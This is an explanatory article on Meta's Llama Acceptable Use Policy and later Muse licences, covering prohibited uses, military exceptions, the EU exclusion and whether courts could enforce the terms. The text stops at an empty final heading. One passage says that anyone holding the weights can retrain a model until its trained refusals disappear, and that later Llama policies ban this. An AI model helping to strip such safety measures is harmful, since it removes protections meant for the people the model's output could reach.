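# Meta's Llama Acceptable Use Policy: what it prohibits and whether it can be enforced

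## What does the policy prohibit, and how does it bind someone who downloads Llama?

Llama is a family of large language models from Meta. Almost anyone who accepts Meta's terms can download the models for free and run them on their own machines, for commercial work as well as research. The terms are in an agreement called the Community License, which Meta reissues for each version of Llama. Every Community License comes with an Acceptable Use Policy, which lists the purposes the user promises not to use the model for. These include fraud, malware, military work and running power grids.

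A user who downloads Llama mainly gets a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The smallest model in the Llama 3.1 release has about eight billion of them. A program on the user's computer loads the file, uses the weights to calculate a likely next fragment of text from the prompt, adds the fragment to the prompt and repeats the calculation. When someone uses a model on its developer's servers, every prompt goes to the developer, who can record it, block it or close the account. Prompts to a downloaded Llama model don't go to Meta, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms that the company cannot see the model's inputs or outputs unless the user sends or publishes them. The user can also retrain the model, which changes the weights, or copy the file for someone else.

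Models that the public can download are called open-weight, whatever conditions come with them. "Open source" is a narrower term, because a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0 lets people use software for any purpose. Meta's policy consists of use restrictions, which limit what people may do with a model rather than who may copy or sell it. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative cites such restrictions as one reason Llama is not open source.

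Other developers have similar policies, choosing which uses to prohibit and writing the prohibitions into their terms of service or model licences, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains. A model card, the technical description released with a model, may also list uses as out of scope, but a longer paper with the same title (2024) points out that such lists have no legal force. For example, the card on Meta's download page for *Llama 3.1 8B* puts languages that Meta does not officially support out of scope, but says developers may adapt the model to them if they follow the licence and the policy.

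### The five groups of prohibited uses

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which covers the most recent Llama version, sorts its prohibitions into five groups. Users promise not to use Llama, "or allow others to use" it, for any of these purposes. A company that offers customers a Llama chatbot is therefore responsible to Meta for what it lets them do with the chatbot, as well as for its own conduct.

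The longest group of prohibitions covers breaking the law or violating other people's rights. Its first list includes terrorism, child exploitation and human trafficking, and ends with "any other criminal activity". A user can also violate the policy by failing to act, for instance by not reporting child sexual abuse material or by omitting legally required age checks. Other clauses cover harassment, discrimination in employment, credit and housing, the unlicensed practice of law or medicine, the collection of sensitive personal information without a legal right to it, infringement of third parties' rights, and malicious code. Most of this conduct is already illegal, so the policy mainly gives Meta grounds to object as well.

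The second group covers activities that risk death or injury, and here the policy goes well beyond the law. Clause 2(a) bars "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also bars anything subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (the US rules on exporting defence equipment and know-how) or to two US statutes on biological and chemical weapons. A defence ministry or a nuclear power station may well break the policy by using Llama, even though using a language model breaks no general law. Other clauses list guns and illegal weapons (including their development), illegal drugs and controlled substances, self-harm, and content meant to incite violence.

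Clause 2(d) bars the "operation of critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery". This prohibits using Llama to run the equipment, even with good intentions. Meta's FAQ defines critical infrastructure as whatever governments consider essential to the functioning of society and the economy, such as highways, bridges, tunnels and utilities. It gives the example of an electric company that manages the grid for the City of Burlington and is considering using Llama to help, which the policy prohibits. Another FAQ answer says that companies registered as critical infrastructure operators under Germany's BSI Act may use Llama for work unrelated to operating the infrastructure, so the Burlington company could presumably use it to draft job advertisements.

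Using Llama to cause a blackout in Burlington would violate clause 1(g), which covers malicious code and anything else that could disable or impair a computer system, and clause 1(a), which covers violence, terrorism and crime in general.

The third group covers deception: fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, impersonation without consent, fake reviews, and passing off Llama's output as human work. Meta defines disinformation more broadly than usual, to include false or misleadingly presented information that "is intended to (or does) mislead or deceive", so an honest mistake could qualify. But the group opens with the word "Intentionally", which a user who had published an error in good faith would surely cite.

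The fourth group prohibits only failing to tell end users about known dangers of an AI system built with Llama. The fifth prohibits having Llama interact with third-party tools, models or software designed to produce unlawful content or to do unlawful or harmful things. It also prohibits presenting those tools' output as connected with Meta or Llama. Read literally, the fifth group would prohibit a security researcher from using Llama to probe a criminal chatbot, because it has no exemption for defensive work.

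### Does the military clause cover harmless paperwork?

The second group opens with a ban on assisting activities "that present a risk of death or bodily harm to individuals", "including use of ..." a list of whole fields, one of which is the military. A clerk at an army base who used Llama to tidy up the canteen's holiday rota would be doing military work that endangers nobody.

The grammar suggests that the clerk's use is allowed. "Including" normally introduces members of the class just named, so a military use would be prohibited only if it presented a risk of death or injury. The neighbouring entries support this reading. Clause 2(c) lists "regulated/controlled substances", which include morphine and many other prescription drugs. If the policy banned every use in the listed fields, a hospital could not use Llama to format a leaflet about painkillers, and it is hard to believe that Meta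 intended that.

The broader reading also has some support. "Related to" is a very loose connection, and "nuclear industries" names a sector rather than an activity. Perhaps Meta decided in advance that these fields are dangerous, so that users can't argue that a particular job is safe. The Burlington answer fits this view, since Meta rules out using Llama to manage the grid without asking whether the use would put anyone at risk. The answer about German operators seems more helpful to the clerk, because it depends on the task and not on the kind of organisation. But clause 2(d) contains the word "operation", and the military clause has no equivalent word to separate fighting from office work.

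The narrow reading probably fits the sentence better, but not by enough for a defence contractor to rely on it. Meta's FAQ has no entry on military use. In it, Meta invites government agencies, their partners, researchers and anyone else whose use is prohibited or not clearly allowed to write in, and it considers requests case by case. Meta has also announced exceptions for some governments.

### What changed between versions

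The Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 policies prohibit the same things. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* and *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* differ only in names and links, as do the Llama 3 and 3.1 texts compared in Diffchecker's *llama 3.1 AUP*. Every substantive change came with Llama 3.2 on 25 September 2024, in the terms Meta posted with the model on the download site Hugging Face (*Llama 3.2 11B Vision*). The Llama 4 policy repeats the 3.2 wording under the new name.

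| Clause | Llama 2 (July 2023), 3 (April 2024) and 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 3.2 (September 2024) and 4 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1(e), personal information | Bars handling sensitive information without the "rights and consents" that the law requires | Adds information about identity; asks only for a legal right, with no separate mention of consent |
| 1(h), safety measures | Absent | Bars intentionally circumventing or removing usage restrictions or safety measures, or enabling functions that Meta disabled |
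| 2(a), military and weapons | Refers to the arms-export regulations only | Adds the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 and the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997 |
| Group 5, third-party tools | Absent | Present |
| Multimodal models in the EU | No restriction | No licence for people domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there |
| All other prohibitions | Same | Same |

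Adding the two weapons statutes changed little, because the older policies, including Llama 2's, already barred illegal weapons, weapon development and all criminal activity. Clause 1(h) matters more in practice. Meta trains its chat models to refuse some requests, but anyone who has the weights can retrain a model until it stops refusing. Doing this to Llama 3.2 or 4 appears to violate the policy, even if the person never asks the model for anything harmful. Llama 3.1 has its own licence and policy, and retraining it this way is not in itself a violation.

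The licences for Llama 2 and 3, though not the policy, forbade people to use the models or their output to improve any other large language model. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two agreements, shows that Meta dropped this ban in July 2024.

It is unclear whether Meta can change a policy after someone has accepted it, because the licence has no clause on amendments. Each policy gives a web address for its "most recent copy", which suggests that Meta might revise the text, but the licence does not specify which copy would govern. Meta has at least moved the policies. The Llama 3.2 licence on Hugging Face links to Meta's older Llama site, while the copy of the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) now on Meta's developer site links to a new address.

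### The exclusion of the European Union

Unlike the rest of the policy, which prohibits particular uses, the paragraph on the EU withholds the licence itself. It applies to multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, and excludes individuals domiciled in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. Meta had announced the decision two months before Llama 3.2 came out. In its statement in Axios' *Scoop* (2024), Meta blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". The Decoder connected the move with Meta's dispute with data protection authorities over training on Europeans' data without their explicit opt-in.

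Llama 3.2 also had a technical barrier. In *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*, Durner quoted a Hugging Face notice that Meta had disallowed EU downloads of the vision models, while the small text-only models stayed available.

Whether a company may build with the multimodal models depends on where it has its principal place of business. According to Meta's FAQ, an American company may have developers in its EU office work with the models, and it may sell the resulting product to European customers. Someone who lives in the EU may use the models in their work for a non-EU company but not for personal projects. A non-EU subsidiary of a European company may also build with them if its EU affiliates take no part in the development or distribution. People in the EU may use finished products that contain the models.

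### How the licence binds the user

The Community License makes the policy, which is otherwise just a web page of rules, part of a contract. That does not mean a court would enforce the contract.

To get the weights from Meta, a user accepts the licence, waits for approval and receives a download link by email, according to the copy of Meta's instructions on Ecosyste.ms. On Hugging Face, the user must also agree to share contact details with Meta. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) treats clicking "I Accept", or using or distributing any part of the model, as agreement. Meta needs the provision on use because someone who gets a copy from a third party may never see the button. The OSAI Index (2025), a register of how open different models are, lists Llama 4 as available through Ollama, a tool for running models locally. The licence text on the Hugging Face page for Meta's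 *Llama 3.1 8B* lacks the sentence about clicking and using, but it still provides that the agreement begins on acceptance or on "access to the Llama Materials".

Clause 1(b)(iv) of the licence requires the licensee (the person or organisation that has accepted the licence) to obey applicable law and the policy. It also incorporates the policy "by reference", which means the policy's text counts as part of the licence. Violating the policy is therefore a breach of the licence.

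A licensee who passes the model on, altered or not, must include a copy of the licence and a short text file with Meta's copyright notice. The Llama 4 licence also requires a prominent "Built with Llama" label, and any model trained with Llama or its output must have a name that begins with "Llama" if it is distributed. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required only the copy and the notice. Neither version requires the licensee to get the recipient's signature. Meta relies instead on the recipient's own use of the model to create the agreement. The policy still applies to people who receive Llama inside a finished product, although they are exempt from the rule that companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the version came out need a separate licence from Meta.

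If a licensee breaches any term, Meta "may terminate" the agreement but does not have to. If it does, the licensee must delete the model and stop using it. The licence does not require Meta to give a warning first or allow time to fix the breach. Licensees must also cover Meta against third parties' claims arising from their use of the model, so a company whose Llama product injured someone could have to pay Meta's costs from the resulting lawsuit.

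California law governs the agreement and California's courts have exclusive jurisdiction, even for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, whose contract is with Meta's Irish subsidiary. Anyone who learns of a violation can report it to Meta at LlamaUseReport@meta.com, which has been in the terms since Llama 2.

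## What exceptions has Meta made, and what terms do its newer models carry?

On 4 November 2024, days after reports that Chinese military researchers had built on Llama, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and companies working for them could use its models. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, explained the decision in a post on Meta's website, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (2024). The news article *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* called the decision "a major change in its policy on military applications". The article also reported that Anthropic was opening its Claude models to US intelligence and defence agencies.

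Clegg's announcement gave the agencies an exception to the policy's ban on using Llama for military work or espionage. He wrote of making Llama "available" to them, but they could already have downloaded it like anyone else.

### Who may use Llama for military work

Clegg named 14 companies that would bring Llama to government agencies, among them the arms manufacturers Lockheed Martin and Anduril, the data company Palantir, and Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. He described what three of them were doing:

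- Oracle was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, so that technicians could diagnose faults faster.
- Lockheed Martin had added it to its "AI Factory" for writing code, analysing data and improving business processes.
- Scale AI was retraining it for national security teams, for tasks such as planning operations and finding adversaries' weaknesses.

Lockheed Martin might not have needed an exception to use Llama to improve its business processes, if the military clause covers only dangerous activities. Scale AI's work is much harder to fit within the policy, since planning a military operation can easily put lives at risk. Amazon and Microsoft, which host Llama for governments on secure clouds, probably need permission too, because the policy forbids licensees to let others use the model for prohibited purposes.

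Clegg gave two main reasons for the change. The first was that language models could help the United States and its allies with logistics, tracking terrorist financing and cyber defence. The second was competition with China. Clegg expected the world to settle on a common open-source standard for AI, as it had with the operating systems Linux and Android, and wanted that standard to be American. This is a good argument for giving Llama to as many developers as possible, which Meta was already doing. It is a weaker argument for military use, because Clegg did not explain why the US military's use of Llama would make developers in other countries more likely to choose it.

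The 2024 post mentioned America's "closest allies" without naming any. In September 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, confirmed in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) that since late 2024 the exception had covered Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, which form the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States. Kaplan also extended the exception to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union (Galvin, 2025).

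Kaplan's example of American military use was a pilot project with the Army's Combined Arms Support Command, which is testing whether AI and virtual reality can speed up routine repairs. He also explained that Llama suits secret work because a government can run it on classified machines and retrain it on classified data without sending anything to an AI company. An intelligence agency would thus see it as an advantage that Meta cannot see what users do with Llama.

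The list includes NATO but not most of its members, so Spain's defence ministry would presumably have to ask Meta for separate permission. Companies in France, Germany and Italy face another obstacle, because the licence for Meta's multimodal models, which include all the Llama 4 models, excludes companies based in the EU. A French arms manufacturer that wanted to use Llama 4 for military work would need Meta to waive both the military ban and the EU exclusion, and Kaplan's post does not mention the exclusion. The manufacturer could avoid the EU exclusion by using an older, text-only Llama.

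### An exception that is not in the policy

Meta did not change the policy to match its announcement. The Llama 4 policy, released in April 2025, five months after Clegg's post, still bans military use with no exemption for governments. Someone who read only the licence and the policy would conclude that the Pentagon was breaking them.

Meta can legally allow this because the ban is a promise to Meta, which Meta can waive. It might do so in a separate agreement with each agency or contractor, or by publicly telling them they may go ahead. Clegg and Kaplan announced who would benefit, but not which clauses Meta was waiving, how long the permission would last or whether Meta could withdraw it.

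A large contractor can settle these questions with Meta directly. That is harder for a small company, such as a ten-person firm that writes scheduling software for one of Lockheed Martin's suppliers. Clegg's exception covers "private sector partners" supporting the agencies' work, but it is unclear how far down the supply chain that extends. The firm would be wise to get an answer in writing.

Leaving the exception out of the policy does make it easy to change. Kaplan added five countries in September 2025 with a blog post. If Meta had listed the exempt countries in the Llama 4 policy that April, it would have had to define terms such as "partner" and then revise the policy to add the five.

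In its FAQ, Meta invites anyone else to request individual permission by email. The invitation covers the whole licence and policy, not only the military clause, so the electric company in Burlington could ask to use Llama on its grid. The FAQ gives no criteria for decisions or deadline for replies, and it does not commit Meta to publishing the results, so two companies with similar plans could get different answers without ever knowing.

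### Is it fair to exempt some armies and not others?

Until November 2024 the military ban applied to every army, so Meta could present it as a neutral rule. Now a French officer may use Llama to plan an operation, but an Indian officer may not use it for the same work. One objection is that the ban has become a tool of American foreign policy. It resembles an export control, except that a company decides who is exempt and an excluded government cannot appeal to a court or regulator.

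Meta's own statements support much of this. Kaplan wrote that Meta would consider adding countries "in consultation with the US government". Clegg wanted the spread of open-source AI to serve the "strategic and geopolitical interests" of the United States and its closest allies. Meta also has commercial reasons to help. Fortune (2024) noted that Meta is an investor in Scale AI, and read Clegg's post largely as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one.

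Meta argues that these governments will use Llama well. Clegg called the contractors' projects "responsible and ethical", and both posts refer to international law and to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding set of principles that the United States and many of its allies have endorsed. The argument has some merit. It isn't obvious that Meta should treat all armies alike, and plenty of people would give a democracy's army a tool that they would refuse to a dictator's. An elected government also has to answer to voters, courts and journalists for what its army does.

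But the list follows American alliances more closely than democracy, since India and Spain are also democratically accountable and are not on it. Neither Clegg nor Kaplan made permission depend on evidence of good conduct. Both wrote that using AI responsibly is up to the countries themselves, and Meta cannot check what they do on classified machines. Meta can therefore reasonably say that it has chosen governments it trusts, but it cannot vouch for how they use the model.

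### Muse Glimmer: no use restrictions in the licence

Llama 4 was the last version of Llama to come with new terms. Meta's 2026 models belong to a family called Muse, and their terms vary. Baseten, a model-hosting company, notes on its *Meta AI* page that Meta "does not use one license for every model".

Meta released Muse Glimmer, the first Muse model with public weights, on 10 August 2026. It has 30 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), and people can run a compressed version on a good home computer. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the model is licensed under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict how people use the software but sets conditions for passing it on, such as including a copy of the licence.

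The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), welcomed the "clean" licence as an improvement on "the janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the open-source organisation OpenUK, as calling it a true open-source licence without commercial restrictions. Brock added that the model is not fully open source, because Meta released the weights without the training data and code.

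Meta seems to have planned a separate usage policy. The model card, which the software company Unsloth reproduces in *Muse Glimmer 30B*, says "Our Usage Policy can be found here", but has the word "link" in brackets where the address should be. Even with a working link, the policy would probably not bind someone who had only downloaded the model, because Apache 2.0, unlike the Llama licence, has no clause making Meta's policy part of the contract. Meta would have to get users to accept the policy in some other way, for instance by requiring them to agree to it before downloading. A company that runs Glimmer for customers could also write the policy into its own terms of service.

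The card's short list of out-of-scope uses adds little. It covers uses that are already illegal, including under trade law, and anything that Apache 2.0 prohibits, but Apache 2.0 does not prohibit use for any particular purpose. The card also says that Glimmer is not intended for people under 18, though a 16-year-old who downloads it does not breach the licence.

The licence therefore lets any country's army use Glimmer for military work without asking Meta, though export controls and sanctions may still prevent it.

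Meta may have felt able to drop the restrictions because it considered Glimmer fairly safe. The card rates its biological, chemical and cyber risks, and the risk of losing control of it, as moderate or lower, and describes its biology and chemistry abilities as roughly in line with those of other models its size. But safety cannot be the whole explanation, because the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B comes with the full policy. Competition probably mattered more. Saini describes the release as an attempt to win developers back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. Clegg used the rivalry with China to justify an exception for the US military in 2024, and by 2026 the same rivalry gave Meta a reason to offer a model with no use restrictions.

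### Muse Spark Open: the military ban returns

On 15 October 2026, Meta released the weights of its next and far larger model, the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, under a new Muse Model License instead of Apache 2.0. The company's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), describes the licence in one sentence, as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. The announcement mentions no restrictions on use.

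Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that Meta prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses of Muse Spark Open, which the Llama policy also prohibits. Riley also reports that products built on the model must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and that developers can adapt the model or include it in their own software for free.

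| | Llama 4 | Muse Glimmer | Muse Spark Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Llama 4 Community License | Apache 2.0 | Muse Model License |
| Military use | Banned, with exceptions for some governments | Allowed | Banned |
| Critical infrastructure | Operating it is banned | Allowed | Banned |
| Label on products | "Built with Llama" | None | "Built with Muse Spark Open" |
| Who needs a separate agreement | Companies whose products had over 700 million monthly users at release | Nobody | Companies that sell the model as a hosted service and have passed $20 million in revenue over 12 months |

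Llama's threshold of 700 million users, shown in the last row, affects only a few of the world's largest technology companies. The $20 million threshold for Muse Spark Open is low enough to apply to many businesses that make money by running models for others, and Meta will have a chance to negotiate terms with each of them.

Clegg and Kaplan announced exceptions only for Llama, before Muse Spark Open existed. Unless Meta has made other arrangements, a US defence contractor with permission to use Llama would need to ask again to use Muse Spark Open. An American army unit can currently use Llama under the exception or Glimmer under Apache 2.0, but would apparently be breaking the licence if it used Muse Spark Open, the most capable of the three.

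The Llama exception looks less important now that Meta has released Glimmer, because a company that objects to the Llama policy can switch models. But Meta still licenses each Llama model under its own Community License and policy, and people who downloaded Llama 4 last year are still bound by its terms. A company that uses both Llama and Glimmer has to follow the rules for each, so it may run Glimmer, but not Llama, on a power grid.

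## Could Meta win in court against someone who breaks the policy?

Meta's chances would depend mainly on whether the user had accepted the licence. Meta has a plausible contract claim against a company that clicked "I Accept" and then broke the policy, though it would struggle to show that the breach caused it any loss. To win against someone who never accepted the licence, Meta would probably need a copyright in the weights, which it may not have.

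Nobody has tested this in court. Henderson and Lemley wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use. As of December 2026, there appears to have been no lawsuit or ruling on the use restrictions in a model licence.

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to copy the work, so anyone who copies it without permission infringes, even if they have never agreed to anything. A licence gives that permission. A contract binds only those who agree to it, but it can cover conduct that has nothing to do with copying.

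### Does copyright protect the weights?

A computer has to copy Llama's weights from its disk into its working memory to run the model. The user needs Meta's permission to make this copy only if copyright protects the weights.

Henderson and Lemley think copyright probably does not protect the weights, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author, but while engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist, and does not treat that person as the author. Henderson and Lemley argue that engineers are at least as remote from the weights as the client is from the picture. Second, copyright excludes procedures, processes and methods of operation, and weights are in effect a procedure for turning an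 input into an output.

The best argument for copyright protection is that weights resemble object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Copying a program's object code is infringement even though people can't read it, and Llama users copy the weights whole. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, which weights are not. That difference is real but may not be decisive, because Meta could point to the judgment its staff exercised in selecting data and shaping the model's answers.

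Meta could also claim the weights as a compilation, because copyright can protect a creative selection of other people's material. But most developers start with huge automated collections of web pages and filter them automatically, which leaves little creative selection to protect. Meta could argue more boldly that a model stores some texts word for word, so copying the model copies any of those texts that Meta owns. Meta would be reluctant to argue this, because authors who sue AI companies make the same argument against them.

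The licence also covers the software that Meta supplies for running Llama. Copyright probably does protect that software, but users can avoid it by running the weights with another program.

Meta has an even weaker claim to Llama's output. The Copyright Office won't register material that a machine produced without creative human input, and if a person contributed enough to count as an author, that person is normally the user. If a licensee posts Llama's output online and a stranger reuses it in a disinformation campaign, the stranger hasn't infringed any copyright of Meta's and hasn't agreed to the policy.

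### Is the policy a condition or a promise?

Even if copyright protects the weights, a licensee who breaks the policy does not necessarily infringe it. A copyright owner who grants a licence normally gives up the right to sue the licensee for infringement and can sue only for breach of contract, unless the licensee acts outside the limits of the licence. US courts call a term that sets such a limit a condition. Other terms are covenants, which are only promises.

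The distinction matters because copyright offers much better remedies. A court can award an infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work without proof of loss, and can order infringing copies seized. Contract damages are generally limited to the actual loss.

Two cases show how courts tell conditions from promises. The first, *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, concerned free software for controlling model trains. The software's licence let people copy and modify the files "provided that" they took steps such as describing their changes. A competitor allegedly used the files in its own product without naming the authors or including the copyright notices. Judge Hochberg (2008) held that these requirements were conditions, partly because "provided that" usually signals a condition under California law, which also governs the Llama licence. The result mattered to open-source developers because they charge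 no fee and so have little to claim in contract damages. Both sides admitted that such damages might be impossible to calculate.

The second case went the other way. Blizzard, which makes the online game World of Warcraft, banned players from using bots, and a company called MDY sold a bot that played the early levels for them. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Judge Callahan (2010) held that the ban was only a promise, because nothing in Blizzard's terms made the licence depend on obeying it. Callahan also required a link between the breach and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work. Callahan borrowed an example from an earlier case, in which a reader may make one copy of a book but must not read the last ten pages. Reading those pages would break a promise without infringing copyright, whereas making a hundred copies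 would infringe.

Running Blizzard's game copies it into memory, as running Llama does, so a player who breaks a rule while playing is also copying the game. Callahan refused to treat that copying as the necessary link between breaking a rule and infringing copyright, because software companies could then turn any behaviour they disliked into infringement.

Most of Meta's policy looks more like the bot ban than the train licence. In the Llama 3.2 licence, Meta says that use "must" adhere to the policy, but it doesn't grant rights "provided that" it does. The clause on companies with over 700 million users reads more like a condition, because they are "not authorized to exercise any of the rights" until Meta agrees. Rewording the policy clause wouldn't solve the whole problem, because someone who uses Llama to write a fraudulent email makes the same copy in memory as someone who writes a birthday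 greeting.

The ban on removing safety measures gives Meta its most promising copyright claim. Retraining Llama until it stops refusing requests changes the weights, and copyright owners have the exclusive right to adapt their work.

Meta could also terminate the licence after any breach and then sue if the user kept running the model. It would no longer matter whether the policy was a condition, because the user would have no licence. But US law lets someone who owns a copy of a program load it into memory to run it. Callahan denied Blizzard's players this defence, partly because Blizzard restricted how they could transfer the game. Meta lets licensees pass Llama on freely, so they would have a better argument that they own their copies.

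A defendant who used Llama 2 or 3 might have another defence. The licences for those models banned using Llama to improve rival language models, and courts can refuse to enforce a copyright while its owner is misusing it to suppress competition.

### What would Meta have to prove under contract law?

For a contract claim, Meta would have to show that the user agreed to the licence, broke it and caused a loss.

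Meta can easily show that people who download Llama from it agreed to the policy. Most US courts enforce online terms if users had reasonable notice of them, and clicking "I Accept" is good evidence of that. Agreement is harder to show when someone downloads a copy that another person posted without the licence. Meta lost on a similar point in 2024, when a federal court in California rejected its claim that the data company Bright Data had broken Facebook's and Instagram's terms, because Bright Data had collected public pages without logging in.

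Whether someone has breached the policy depends on the clause. The Burlington electric company would struggle to deny a breach if it let Llama manage the grid, but the clerk with the canteen rota would have a good defence.

Meta's greatest difficulty would be showing a loss. In X's similar case against Bright Data, Judge William Alsup wrote that a breach of contract without damage "is not actionable" in California, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*. Meta gives Llama away, so a prohibited use does not deprive it of a fee. It could claim harm to its reputation, but that harm is hard to quantify. The loss would be clearer if a victim sued Meta over something a licensee did with Llama, because licensees promise to cover such claims.

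Meta may care more about stopping the use than about money. It could ask a court for an injunction ordering the violator to stop. An American company that ignored the injunction would risk being held in contempt.

### Could copyright law block the contract claim?

Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims that amount to copyright claims. It can do so even when copyright does not protect the material, because Congress deliberately left some things free to copy, and a company should not be able to regain control of them by posting terms on a website. Meta could therefore lose its copyright claim because the weights are unprotected, and then face the argument that its contract claim is an attempt to avoid that result.

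Courts disagree about how far preemption goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an ordinary contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only the people who agreed to it. The Second Circuit applied preemption more broadly in a 2022 ruling on the lyrics website Genius's lawsuit against Google for copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its terms only tried to control copying.

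Meta would have a stronger case than Genius, because its policy mostly restricts what people do with Llama. Henderson and Lemley think courts may accept such restrictions more readily than bans on copying or competing. For instance, a ban on impersonation protects privacy, and a ban on malicious code protects public safety.

Alsup's ruling against X is more worrying for Meta. X had tried to stop Bright Data from collecting and selling public posts that X did not own. Alsup held that enforcing X's mass-market terms would create a private copyright system that conflicted with the one Congress had enacted. Guy Rub praised this approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog. He pointed out that it let Alsup avoid many Ninth Circuit decisions that had allowed contract claims to proceed. Henderson and Lemley warn that the same reasoning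 could defeat rules on responsible use. They argue that it shouldn't defeat rules that protect outsiders, since Alsup would have let privacy laws stand.

A more recent ruling from the same federal district favours Meta's position. Reddit sued Anthropic for breach of contract and other claims, alleging that it collected Reddit posts to train Claude. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that these were really copyright claims. Mondaq's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims* reports that Judge Trina Thompson disagreed in March 2026 and sent the case back to state court. She decided only which court should hear the case, not whether Anthropic had broken a contract. Still, if a claim about copying posts can avoid preemption, a claim about military use should have a better chance.

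### Three users and an armed drone

Suppose an American company, a hobbyist and a foreign military institute each use Llama 3.2 to write software that helps an armed drone choose targets. None has an exception. All three would be breaking the policy, even if its military clause covers only dangerous work.

The company is in Ohio and accepted the licence on Meta's website. Meta has a good case that the company agreed to the licence and breached it, but the company could try to have the contract claim dismissed if Meta has no measurable loss. Meta's realistic aim would be an injunction. It could also terminate the licence and sue for infringement if the company kept using the model, with damages of up to $150,000 if copyright protects the weights. Meta could enforce a judgment fairly easily, because the company has property in the United States and Ohio's courts would honour a Californian judgment.

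The hobbyist, also American, took a copy from a website that showed no terms. Under the licence, using Llama counts as acceptance, but a court is unlikely to hold someone to terms they had no reasonable chance to see. If the download still contained Meta's copyright notice, which names the licence, Meta could argue that the notice warned the hobbyist.

A copyright claim would suit Meta better here. The hobbyist never received permission to copy the weights, so Meta would not need to show that the policy is a condition of the license. The hobbyist could reply that the Community License covers everyone who uses Llama, but would then be admitting that the policy applies to them. They would be safer arguing that copyright does not protect weights at all. Meta would also have to find out about the drone before it could sue, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral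 Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for detecting violations as "severely lacking". If Meta won, it could collect only what the hobbyist could afford to pay.

Meta might have a stronger case against whoever posted the copy. That person may have accepted the licence, which requires anyone who passes Llama on to include the licence text. This requirement concerns distribution, an exclusive right of copyright owners, and it resembles the notice requirements in the model-train case.

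The military institute is in a country outside Meta's exceptions. If one of its researchers accepted the licence with authority to bind the institute, Meta can sue the institute for breach of contract in California. The institute could respond that US courts generally cannot hear claims against foreign states. Meta could invoke the exception for commercial activity by arguing that accepting a software licence is commercial, whatever the software is for. Copyright would be harder to use, because American copyright law generally doesn't apply to copying abroad. Meta would probably have to rely on local law, and Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who doubt that weights are protected in Canada or the EU.

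Even if Meta won, it probably couldn't enforce the judgment, so the institute could ignore the case. Meta would need courts in the institute's country to act against that country's own armed forces, and US law shields a foreign military's property from seizure.

### The closest Meta has come to enforcement

After the first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted unofficial copies. In a takedown request, the sender claims a copyright and asks the host to remove the material. The host usually complies to avoid liability, without any court deciding whether the copyright exists. If the person who posted the material objects, the host can restore it unless the copyright owner sues.

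Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the requests. The episode shows that Meta was willing to claim copyright in its model, but it concerned unauthorised copying, not misuse, and it produced no ruling on the weights.

A dispute between two legal technology companies, Fastcase and Alexi, is closer in one respect, because it concerns limits on use. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight*, Fastcase licensed legal data to Alexi and later accused it of breaching their agreement by using the data for generative AI. Alexi denied any breach, and Fastcase terminated the licence and sued. Meta's position would differ because it would be enforcing standard terms against one of many people who had downloaded a free model, rather than an agreement with a single business partner.

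Meta also has reasons not to bring a test case. AI companies defend their collection of other people's data, so a judge may have little sympathy when one tries to restrict how others use its model. A defeat could strengthen the preemption rules that make it harder for Meta to enforce Facebook's and Instagram's terms against companies that collect data from their pages.

### Are the terms still worth having?

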